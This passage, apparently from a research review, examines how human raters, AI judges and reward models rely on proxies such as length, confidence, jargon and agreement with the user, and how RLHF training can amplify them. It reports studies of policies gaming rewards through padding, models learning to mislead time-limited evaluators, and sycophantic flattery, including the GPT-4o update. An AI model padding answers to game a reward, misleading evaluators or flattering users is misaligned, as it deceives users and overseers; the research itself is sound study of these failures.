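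DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless and 21 when they were useful, where the regression's was 23. The two were close in the second case only because the proxies had become useful. Reliance that stays the same regardless of what a proxy predicts behaves like a taste in the sense of Bohren and colleagues' model, and it contradicts two of the three predictions drawn from Phelps.

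Part of the reliance came from how the prompt displayed the proxies. Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy into four categories and labelled the categories either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes, which gave the same information. With codes instead of levels, reliance fell from 26.8 to 10.1 points for Qwen, from 8.6 to −1.5 for Sonnet, and from 7.3 to 2.0 for GPT. DeepSeek's fell from 10.1 to 4.6, but that difference could be due to chance. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the levels were more available, because a model can guess without examples that a higher level means greater need, but can learn what a code means only from the examples.

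Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records, with the patient's insurer and source of admission as the proxies. These categories have no obvious order, and replacing them changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average. However, Sonnet gave insurance too much weight when they made it mildly predictive, even though it is an unordered label. Changing a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid then moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points, although the true rule justified only 10.4.

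Accuracy was a poor indicator of these errors, as it was with Wang and colleagues' two reward models. In one condition, the models' reliance differed by 16.7 points, but their accuracy differed by only about two.

The four models in this experiment acted as judges using the eighty examples in a prompt, with their weights fixed, whereas a reward model's weights change as it trains on thousands of comparisons. The findings therefore apply most directly to language models used as raters.

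### Counting the cost of extracting features

The optimal weight is defined for a predictor that can use every feature in its input without any limit on resources. Real learners have limited data, training time and memory, so relying on an easy feature may be the best they can do. Economists and psychologists call this behaviour boundedly rational.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the argument a precise form. They score a rule by how many bits it takes to describe the rule and then the labels of N examples with its help:

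total bits = bits for the rule + N × bits per label

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits to encode per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The colour rule gives the shorter total description for fewer than 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does for more. A learner with fewer than 5,000 examples would therefore be right to use colour, even though shape predicts the labels better.

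Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify by size. With more data, the networks switched from using the digit's colour to using its shape at about the point the formula predicted. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data didn't always lead to a better rule, since when the images also contained watermarks that predicted the label well but were hard to memorise, networks with enough data switched from shape to watermarks.

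Other work supports the same trade-off. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) predicted the outputs of small Transformers almost perfectly throughout training by weighing the accuracy of competing strategies against their complexity. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) describes language models that change strategy as a puzzle becomes more complex, even though they were not explicitly rewarded for saving computation.

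If limited resources cause over-reliance, giving a learner more resources should reduce it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' results are consistent with this: agents that could remember their partners' conduct relied less on colour. They still relied on it more than they needed to, perhaps because learning to use the badges was difficult.

More data also helped in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), which uses Hermann and colleagues' definitions. Each feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make a feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive. With two features, both Transformers and simpler networks learned to use the better one in every case with 80,000 or more examples.

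The results were worse with five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one harder feature that was always right. Transformers often failed to learn the hard feature if it was long, even with an unlimited supply of new examples. The reason seems to be training time, because varied data slowed their learning. The transformers handled noise better than the simpler networks but had more trouble with features of low availability. They also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network type.

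Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks were more biased is harder to reconcile with bounded rationality. A deeper network can compute everything a shallower one can, so limited capacity should affect it less. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to compute the core feature, and linear networks came close to the optimal weights with the same 3,200 examples, so the deeper networks had enough data and capacity to do as well.

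A defender could reply that deeper networks find the less available feature harder to learn, so relying on the shortcut is still rational for them. Marty and colleagues' method allows this defense, because they estimate how many bits a rule takes from how quickly a network learns it. But by that standard, almost any preference that slows a network's learning of other features would count as rational. The standard is useful for predicting what a network will learn, but it can't show that the network's design is good. Developers who can choose another design don't have to treat this one's learning difficulties as fixed.

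LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof creates a similar difficulty. Without the shortcut, their network could have learned XOR with the training it had. Extra information shouldn't hurt a rational learner, since it can ignore what it doesn't need. But in the case they prove, exceptions to the shortcut are so rare that failing to learn XOR hardly affects accuracy on the training data, so a defender of the rational model could say that XOR wasn't worth learning.

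Limited resources are an even weaker explanation for Wu and Xiao's results. The eighty examples were enough for a simple regression to stop relying on useless proxies, and the language models also stopped when the prompt included the scoring rule. In the test of ordered labels, Qwen was allowed extra reasoning, but its reliance was still the highest of the four models. Some evidence does support the explanation, because as Wu and Xiao increased the number of fields from six to eighteen, the pattern became harder for Sonnet to learn and its reliance on useless proxies rose from 15.7 to 23.2 points. But this happened only when the useful fields gave distinct clues, and reliance fell when those fields overlapped.

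People can also over-rely on a proxy when doing so saves them nothing. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) turned Phelps's model into an experiment. Participants saw dots for a split second and estimated how many there were. They knew the number came from either a green group with an average of 40 or an orange group with an average of 60, and they learned which before seeing the dots.

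The participants gave the group average too little weight, which by itself would have made them discriminate less than an ideal estimator. But knowing the group also distorted their perception, so they saw too many dots for the orange group and too few for the green. The distortion had the larger effect, and overall they discriminated too much.

When participants saw the dots before learning the group, the distortion disappeared with practice, and their estimates were no less accurate. Esponda and colleagues conclude that rational inattention, the idea behind Echenique and Li's model, can't explain the distortion, because the distortion made the estimates for each group wrong on average. A rater judging answers is in a similar position to the participants who learned the group first, since the rater can usually see how long an answer is before reading it.

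## Measurements of raters and trained reward models

The optimal weight on a proxy isn't known for real preference data, so researchers compare judgments with an outside standard. They usually compare raters' judgments with those of someone who checked more carefully, and reward models' scores with either people's preferences or the known answers to questions.

### Raters and the effort of checking

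Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and much more than factual errors did. The crowdworkers also agreed far more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is full agreement).

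This is roughly what Arrow's model predicts, since a refusal is easy to spot but checking a fact takes work. The result could also arise because raters think a refusal is worse than a mistake, or because noisy error labels make factual errors look less important in the statistics than they are.

A second result from Hosking and colleagues is harder to explain away. They included some texts that answered a different question. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The crowdworkers seem to have used their overall impression of a text as a proxy for its accuracy.

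To test the effect of confidence, the researchers told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

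Crowdworkers may be right to trust confident people in daily life, where people tend to be confident about what they know. In this experiment, the models sounded confident because they had been instructed to. The crowdworkers were therefore applying a belief about people to models, for which it didn't hold. A reward model makes a similar error when it rewards length in responses from a policy that has learned to pad.

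The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, but the crowdworkers' estimates were about the same for both. So besides relying on a misleading proxy for accuracy, the crowdworkers largely ignored a useful one. The researchers' own judgments served as the standard, which is a weakness because they had also designed the experiment.

Newer work on confidence points the same way. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from an AI partner in a puzzle game and judged whether it had placed a piece correctly:

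| What participants saw | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A generic message | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| A description of the move | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| A hedged message | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 53.7 | 30.1% |

The AI placed only 36% of the pieces correctly in these puzzles, so people who read a generic message trusted the AI far too much. Reading a hedge protected people from wrong moves nearly as well as seeing the board did. The title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates that people also trust overconfident models too much in other languages.

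Explanations can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers. People rated one kind of explanation as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although the AI had produced that explanation separately, after answering.

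### Raters with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a passage of several thousand words. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been wrong half the time. Before the researchers trained the model on human feedback, the evaluators were already wrong 41% to 43% of the time, and they accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. After that training, they accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers.

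The increase is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. Their criticism is about the training, so it mostly doesn't affect the finding that evaluators had a high error rate before training.

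In a second task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They typically wrote two or three simple tests. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest official tests, but only 0.49 with whether it passed all of them. The first figure is almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between two students' verdicts, which suggests that the labels mostly reflected whether a program passed a quick check.

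*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the best performers didn't improve the accuracy of people checking AI annotations of tables of emissions data, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the only problem. Participants showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they missed fewer of its mistakes. Their prior attitude seems to have mattered more than their experience with the AI, since its accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they judged the next seven.

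These results only partly fit Arrow's model. Raters check less when checking is hard, and they rely instead on general beliefs about confident text or about AI. But the employers in his model would respond to a bonus and learn from the first three screens.

### Raters and agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset using 23 features, then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The resulting formula was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

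The researchers then tested crowdworkers on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the crowdworkers chose, without looking anything up, between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed with the misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. As Phelps would predict, they relied less on the content when they were less able to judge it.

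Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated the analysis of preference data with a larger sample and a better measure. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim, and also recorded whether the claim was valid. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

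| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Equal | Less agreeable answer won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Sharma and colleagues' finding holds up in HH-RLHF, the dataset they used, but the preference for agreement almost disappears in Community Alignment. The three projects used different people, questions and instructions, and any of these could explain the difference.

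Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest one possible reason. Raters may favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because an answer that agrees with the user then also agrees with the rater. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test judged answers addressed to somebody else, and usually chose the truthful one. But nobody seems to have run a comparison that varied only who wrote the question.

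A gap like those in the table also doesn't determine what a reward model will learn. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in an ideal case, a reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score only if their log-odds of beating corrections are positive on average. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. Its log-odds of winning are about 0.41 against each of the nine and −4.6 against the tenth, which average to −0.09. The reward model would therefore score the corrections slightly higher on average, even though raters chose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons.

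### How reward models differ from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people using rewritten pairs like the two answers about exercise. They rewrote each answer once to add a feature and again to remove it, so that both versions showed signs of rewriting. They tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, and three general language models acting as judges. For most features, three crowdworkers also judged each of 100 pairs. For vagueness, which required expert knowledge, the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

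They report two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of the three people choose differently.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 33.7%. So people tended to reject padding when it was the only difference. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. The models didn't favour jargon overall, but they chose it more than twice as often as people did.

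The correlation between a feature and the choice, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive for the models, but the difference in sign is more important. Noise in three people's votes would weaken any correlation with their choices but wouldn't normally reverse it.

Miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the reward models and people chose differently, was about 15% for list structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. This rate depends on how often each side chooses the feature. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about equally often, so they would disagree in only about 19% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The low miscalibration for lists therefore mostly reflects the fact that both usually chose lists.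 For jargon, unrelated choices would produce 48% disagreement, so the models' choices did not help predict people's in those pairs.

The human raters also disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. On this measure, three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. The actual averages were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreement with the user. A reward model could hardly match the majority on each pair when the raters' votes were so close to chance. Their overall tendency to reject padding is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on any single vote.

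### Whether the training labels explain the difference

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

The labels explain the models' preference for lists. The models choose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but this doesn't necessarily exaggerate the 65.5% preference in the labels. A model chooses whichever response scores higher, however small the gap, so its choices can be more one-sided than the labels.

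The case of jargon is less clear. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with real expertise, which would explain why answers that used them won 54.4% of the time. The rewritten answers added the terms without adding expertise, which people could detect but the reward models mostly could not. In Phelps's terms, the models judged the content less accurately, so relying more on a proxy made sense. But 54.4% is a weak signal, and some of it probably reflects other features of the same answers.

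The evidence for exaggeration is strongest for length. Length correlated with the training labels about as much as with people's choices in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned against the longer version. These labels therefore provided little basis for favouring length. This isn't proof, because length could still help predict the labels once a model accounts for the other features. The models' preference for length might also come from the underlying language model, or from how easily a network can extract it.

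Language models acting as judges favoured agreement with the user more than people or reward models did. On questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, the judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and reward models slightly less often than people. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may therefore get labels that favour agreement much more strongly.

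### Correct answers that lose points

Questions with known answers avoid the noise in human votes. Fein and colleagues used them to test an older reward model based on the DeBERTa network and four recent ones. To test the effect of length, they compared how often each model ranked a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. The short solutions averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. To test agreement, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to questions that the model otherwise got right.

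| Reward model | Accuracy with short correct solutions | Accuracy with wordy correct solutions | Accuracy lost to a hedge (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |

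DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. Its 83.7% score comes almost entirely from choosing the longer text. The other models judged the mathematics fairly well but lost 7 to 25 points when the correct solution was wordy, so the curation of their training data seems to have overcorrected for length.

The same four models still gave longer answers higher scores across RewardBench2, a broad collection of test questions, with correlations between about 0.27 and 0.47. This is consistent with the mathematics result, because some questions call for long answers and also tend to get high scores, which raises the correlation across the collection. In a separate test that compared answers to the same question, the correlation averaged only about 0.10 in size. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation would conclude that these models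 favour length, and might make the overcorrection worse.

Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a hedged correct answer above any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. The models mostly failed the second requirement too. When Skywork-Qwen-8B wrongly ranked a correct answer below another, it should have preferred a hedged version of the answer it ranked lower, but it preferred the confident version in 79% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

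Either a taste for confidence or statistical discrimination could produce this pattern. If hedged answers are wrong more often in ordinary data, a hedge is evidence against any answer, whatever its other qualities, so the confident version should always score a little higher. The 22.6-point loss is more informative, because in those cases the hedge outweighed what the model could detect in the answer itself. A weight that large would be optimal only if hedged answers lost very often in the training labels, and Fein and colleagues didn't measure how often they lost.

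They tested whether reward models treat confidence sensibly by adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer. A model that did so would score the "high" label highest mainly for answers it ranked first. The correlation between the label a model scored highest and whether it had ranked the answer first was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for DeBERTa.

The order of answer options is a clearer case. The researchers moved the correct answer through every position, so position carried no information about correctness, and the employer in Phelps's model would give it no weight. When the question listed the options in a sentence, the recent models' accuracy differed by up to 24 points between the first and last position, although the gap was close to zero on some benchmarks.

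The two Skywork-Qwen models also offer a small test of Phelps's prediction that reliance on proxies falls as judgments of content improve. They share a training method and a model family, but one is larger and judges content better. The larger model was less affected by a hedge and favored answers that agreed with mistaken users far less often. Both results fit the prediction, but the larger model penalized wordy solutions at least as much as the smaller one did.

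### Agreement and familiar style

All five models that Fein and colleagues tested sometimes sided with a user's wrong suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 58% of the time, and agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time. Each model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, so the researchers count siding with the wrong one as a clear failure. But a model can rank an answer first while scoring it only slightly above the alternatives, and an unsure evaluator may reasonably defer to a user who is usually right. To rule out this explanation, the test would also have to account for the size of the gap.

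Sharma and colleagues found a similar dependence on difficulty in the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. For 95% of the misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction. That figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

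Shapira and colleagues used a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user's false belief and 64 correcting it for each question, then scored them with several public reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so the reward models don't uniformly reward agreement over correction.

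Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores tracked how much an answer resembled a particular language model's writing, a proxy that human raters could not easily see. They used ten language models to calculate the probability of each of 4,800 answers, and compared each model's figure with the median of the others. An unusually high probability under one model meant that the answer resembled that model's writing. The reward models' scores correlated with this resemblance by about 0.1 on average, and by 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, either positively or negatively.

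They interpret this as a bias toward or against familiar styles. However, the answers came from 24 language models, some of which presumably write better answers than others. Style then works like group membership in Phelps's model, because it indicates which language model wrote the answer and so how good the answer is likely to be. Separating this effect from a bias would require comparing styles among answers of equal quality.

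### Proxies that track people

Some features of an answer, such as its dialect, are tied to a group of speakers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) compared how reward models score matching texts in African American Language and mainstream American English. The models' scores agreed with human preferences about four percentage points less often on the African American Language texts. These texts also often received lower scores, and replies in mainstream English scored higher even when the user had written in African American Language.

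In Phelps's model, the lower accuracy can't explain the lower scores, because a less reliable reading doesn't lower a group's estimates on average. The reward models must also have learned that such texts are worse, or that raters choose them less often.

### Sorting the proxies

The measurements allow a rough sorting of proxies by where a reward model's reliance on them comes from:

| Proxy | Labels and raters | Reward models | Likely source |
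|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | Chosen 65.5% of the time in training data | Choose lists about as often as people do | Warranted by the labels |
| Jargon | Chosen 54.4% of the time, but people reject it when it adds nothing | Choose it in nearly half of pairs | Mostly exaggerated by the model |
| Length | People tend to reject padding | Some favour it and newer ones often penalise it | Exaggerated by the model, in either direction |
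| Vagueness | Expert judges often disagree with the models | Choose it in about 61% of pairs | Exaggerated by the model |
| Confidence | Raters miss more errors in assertive answers | A hedge costs 22.6 points of accuracy | Raters' misplaced trust, perhaps exaggerated by the model |
| Agreement | A weak preference that varies by dataset | Varies widely between models | A preference of raters |

List structure is the only feature that strictly fits statistical discrimination. It predicted the labels, and the reward models relied on it about as much as people did. A model that exaggerates a proxy relies on it more than the labels justify, which Phelps's ideal employer would not do. When raters just like a feature, neither they nor a reward model that copies them is inferring anything about quality. Even lists might be a feature that raters just like, since nobody has established whether raters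 take a list as a sign of careful work or find it pleasant to read.

Agreement is the hardest proxy to classify, because raters may treat it as a sign of truth. Suppose 70% of users' claims are right, and a rater's quick check suggests that one of them is wrong. If such checks are right 65% of the time, the claim still has a 56% chance of being right, so an ideal rater should choose the answer that agrees with it. If the checks are right 80% of the time, that chance falls to 37%, and the rater should choose the correction. Even a rater who does not want to please anyone would therefore favour agreement when claims are hard to check.

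If rational reliance on proxies fully explained the preference for agreement, the preference should weaken when the user is clearly wrong. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures for moral and interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement fell from 14.7 points for contested claims to 3.4 for invalid ones in HH-RLHF, and from +3.3 to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Both changes are what one would expect if raters care about the truth and can partly recognise it.

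In Chatbot Arena, however, the gap rose from 19.6 to 23.4. Voters there choose between answers to their own questions, so they may prefer agreement because they enjoy hearing that they are right or because they believe the mistaken claim. Across the datasets, the preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Such users aren't obviously more likely to be right, so at least some of the preference probably comes from a wish to please.

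## Training experiments in which answers adapt to the reward

In most of the measurements so far, reward models scored a fixed set of answers. Training changes the policy's answers in ways that raise the score, so the correlation that justified a proxy's weight may no longer hold.

### Predicting with a proxy and optimising it

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Applicants who learn about this will contribute more. Miller and colleagues call such a response improvement if it raises the applicant's true quality along with the prediction, and gaming if it raises only the prediction. Contributing more is therefore improvement if it teaches applicants to program, and gaming if contributions are only a result of skill.

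One of their examples, adapted to this company, shows why a good predictor can't distinguish skill gained through practice from trivial contributions. An applicant's skill equals practice plus luck, and contributions equal skill plus noise. Practice, luck and noise each have variance 1 and average zero. The company's best estimate of skill is then two-thirds of the contributions, which is Phelps's formula with γ = 2/3. If an applicant gains one point of skill through practice, contributions rise by one point and the estimate rises by two-thirds of a point. If another applicant uploads one point's worth of trivial contributions, the estimate rises by the same amount, but skill doesn't change.

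Which of these happens depends on what is easier for the applicant. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on contributions can still produce better engineers if practising and contributing together takes less effort than contributing alone. Likewise, a bonus for length produces useful detail or padding, depending on which the model learns more easily in training.

### Training on length alone

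Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in score from training came from length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels based on upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with AI-generated labels). They sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared the scores in each band before and after training. Any gain within a band couldn't come from length.

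| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
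| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes.)

In WebGPT, length predicted the labels only slightly better than chance, yet it accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. The reward model may still have given length the optimal weight. It matched only 61.5% of the labels, so it could detect little about an answer's content, and most of the variation in its scores could come from length even at that weight. But a policy trained to raise the score will change whatever raises it most easily, and here that was length.

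For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward formula gives its highest value at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward.

Language models judged these contests, and they may favour long answers. To check this, Singhal and colleagues also tested the longest of eight answers from the starting model. In WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern. Training on length must therefore have improved something else that the judges valued. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive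 filler, so the policy became more descriptive instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% in WebGPT and 51% in RLCD. If they are right, the penalty turned some of the gaming into improvement. On Stack, however, the longest of eight answers won 57% of the time, so the judges there may just have favoured length.

### Newer reward models

Two 2026 studies used the same newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and reached different conclusions about length.

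In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues used a reward model to train a small Qwen model on 5,000 chat prompts. Its win rate against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 26.5% to 79.4%. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the final figure only to 77.0%, so most of the gain came from something other than length, unlike in WebGPT. The adjustment doesn't cover proxies such as confidence or agreement, but these can't easily explain the model's improvement in mathematics. Its accuracy on a set of problems rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, although the reward model never saw the correct answers. This was almost as large a gain as when Yin and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly.

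In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen models already trained for chat. With the ordinary reward, the larger model's average answer on Arena-Hard, a chat test, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for long answers, the model scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra length wasn't necessary for the higher score. With the ordinary reward, the smaller model's answers on AlpacaEval, another chat test, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

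The starting models may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues' model had no chat training and could gain a lot of reward by learning to answer well. A model that already answers well has less room to improve, so padding may be the easiest way to raise its score. But the two studies also used different prompts and training algorithms.

Answers can also get longer for reasons unrelated to a bonus for length. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes responses that lengthened rapidly during training, mostly in the model's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't judge. Longer reasoning can't explain Li and colleagues' result, because their models answered without any.

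### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. Their analysis begins with the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correction:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. In the ideal case described earlier, B is the gap in average score between agreeing answers and corrections. With an imperfect reward model, Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still gives agreement the higher average score, as long as B is large compared with the model's errors.

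The policy comes next. As before, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), and a smaller β means stronger training. If p is the share of agreeing answers at the start, training changes that share by

p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

M₁ is the average of e^(score/β) among the agreeing answers, M₀ is the average among the corrections, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement rises if M₁ is larger than M₀. When training is weak, the group with the higher average score nearly always has the larger M, so the sign of B determines whether agreement rises or falls. When training is strong, the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers most of the influence on M₁ and M₀.

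Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the policy starts out correcting this half the time. Every correction scores 1. Most agreeing answers score 0, but a tenth of them are unusually charming and score 2. With β = 1, training multiplies the probability of a correction by e, or 2.72, leaves that of a plain agreeing answer alone, and multiplies that of a charming one by e², or 7.39. Dividing by the total, 2.18, makes the probabilities sum to one. Smaller values of β give the other rows:

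| β | Corrections | Plain agreement | Charming agreement | All agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 7% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 0.3% | 84% | 85% |

The raters behind these scores would choose the correction in 68% of comparisons, and B is −0.8. The reward model predicts their choices perfectly. Mild training makes the policy more truthful, but stronger training makes it agree with the false belief 85% of the time. Best-of-N selection follows the same pattern, with agreement falling to 23% at N = 4 and rising to 96% at N = 64.

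The factor p(1 − p) is small if the policy almost never agrees with the false belief at the start, so training has little agreement to amplify. This protection is limited when β is small. If agreeing answers score 0.41 higher and β is 0.1, training raises their share from 1% to 37%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with best-of-N selection. On questions where the reward model had, on average, scored answers that agreed with the user higher, the policy's selected answers agreed more often as N grew, and on the other questions they agreed less often. The researchers had measured those scores on answers that a different model wrote under instructions to agree with the user or correct them, so the result shows that the reward model's preference carried over to answers the policy wrote without those instructions.

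A policy trained on a reward model also agreed with false beliefs more often than it had before that training. The experiments used small public reward models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the style of the answers, so part of the measured preference may be for style.

Models can also pick up this behaviour before they are trained on a reward. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from before any chat training to final release. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it changed the model's probabilities. Every model already deferred to such claims before chat training, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving up an answer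 when the user objects was mostly absent before chat training but appeared in every later version, including those that had only learned to imitate example answers. Preference training can strengthen both habits, but it didn't create either of them in the models where Yao and colleagues could separate the stages.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward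 signal, which had limited sycophancy.

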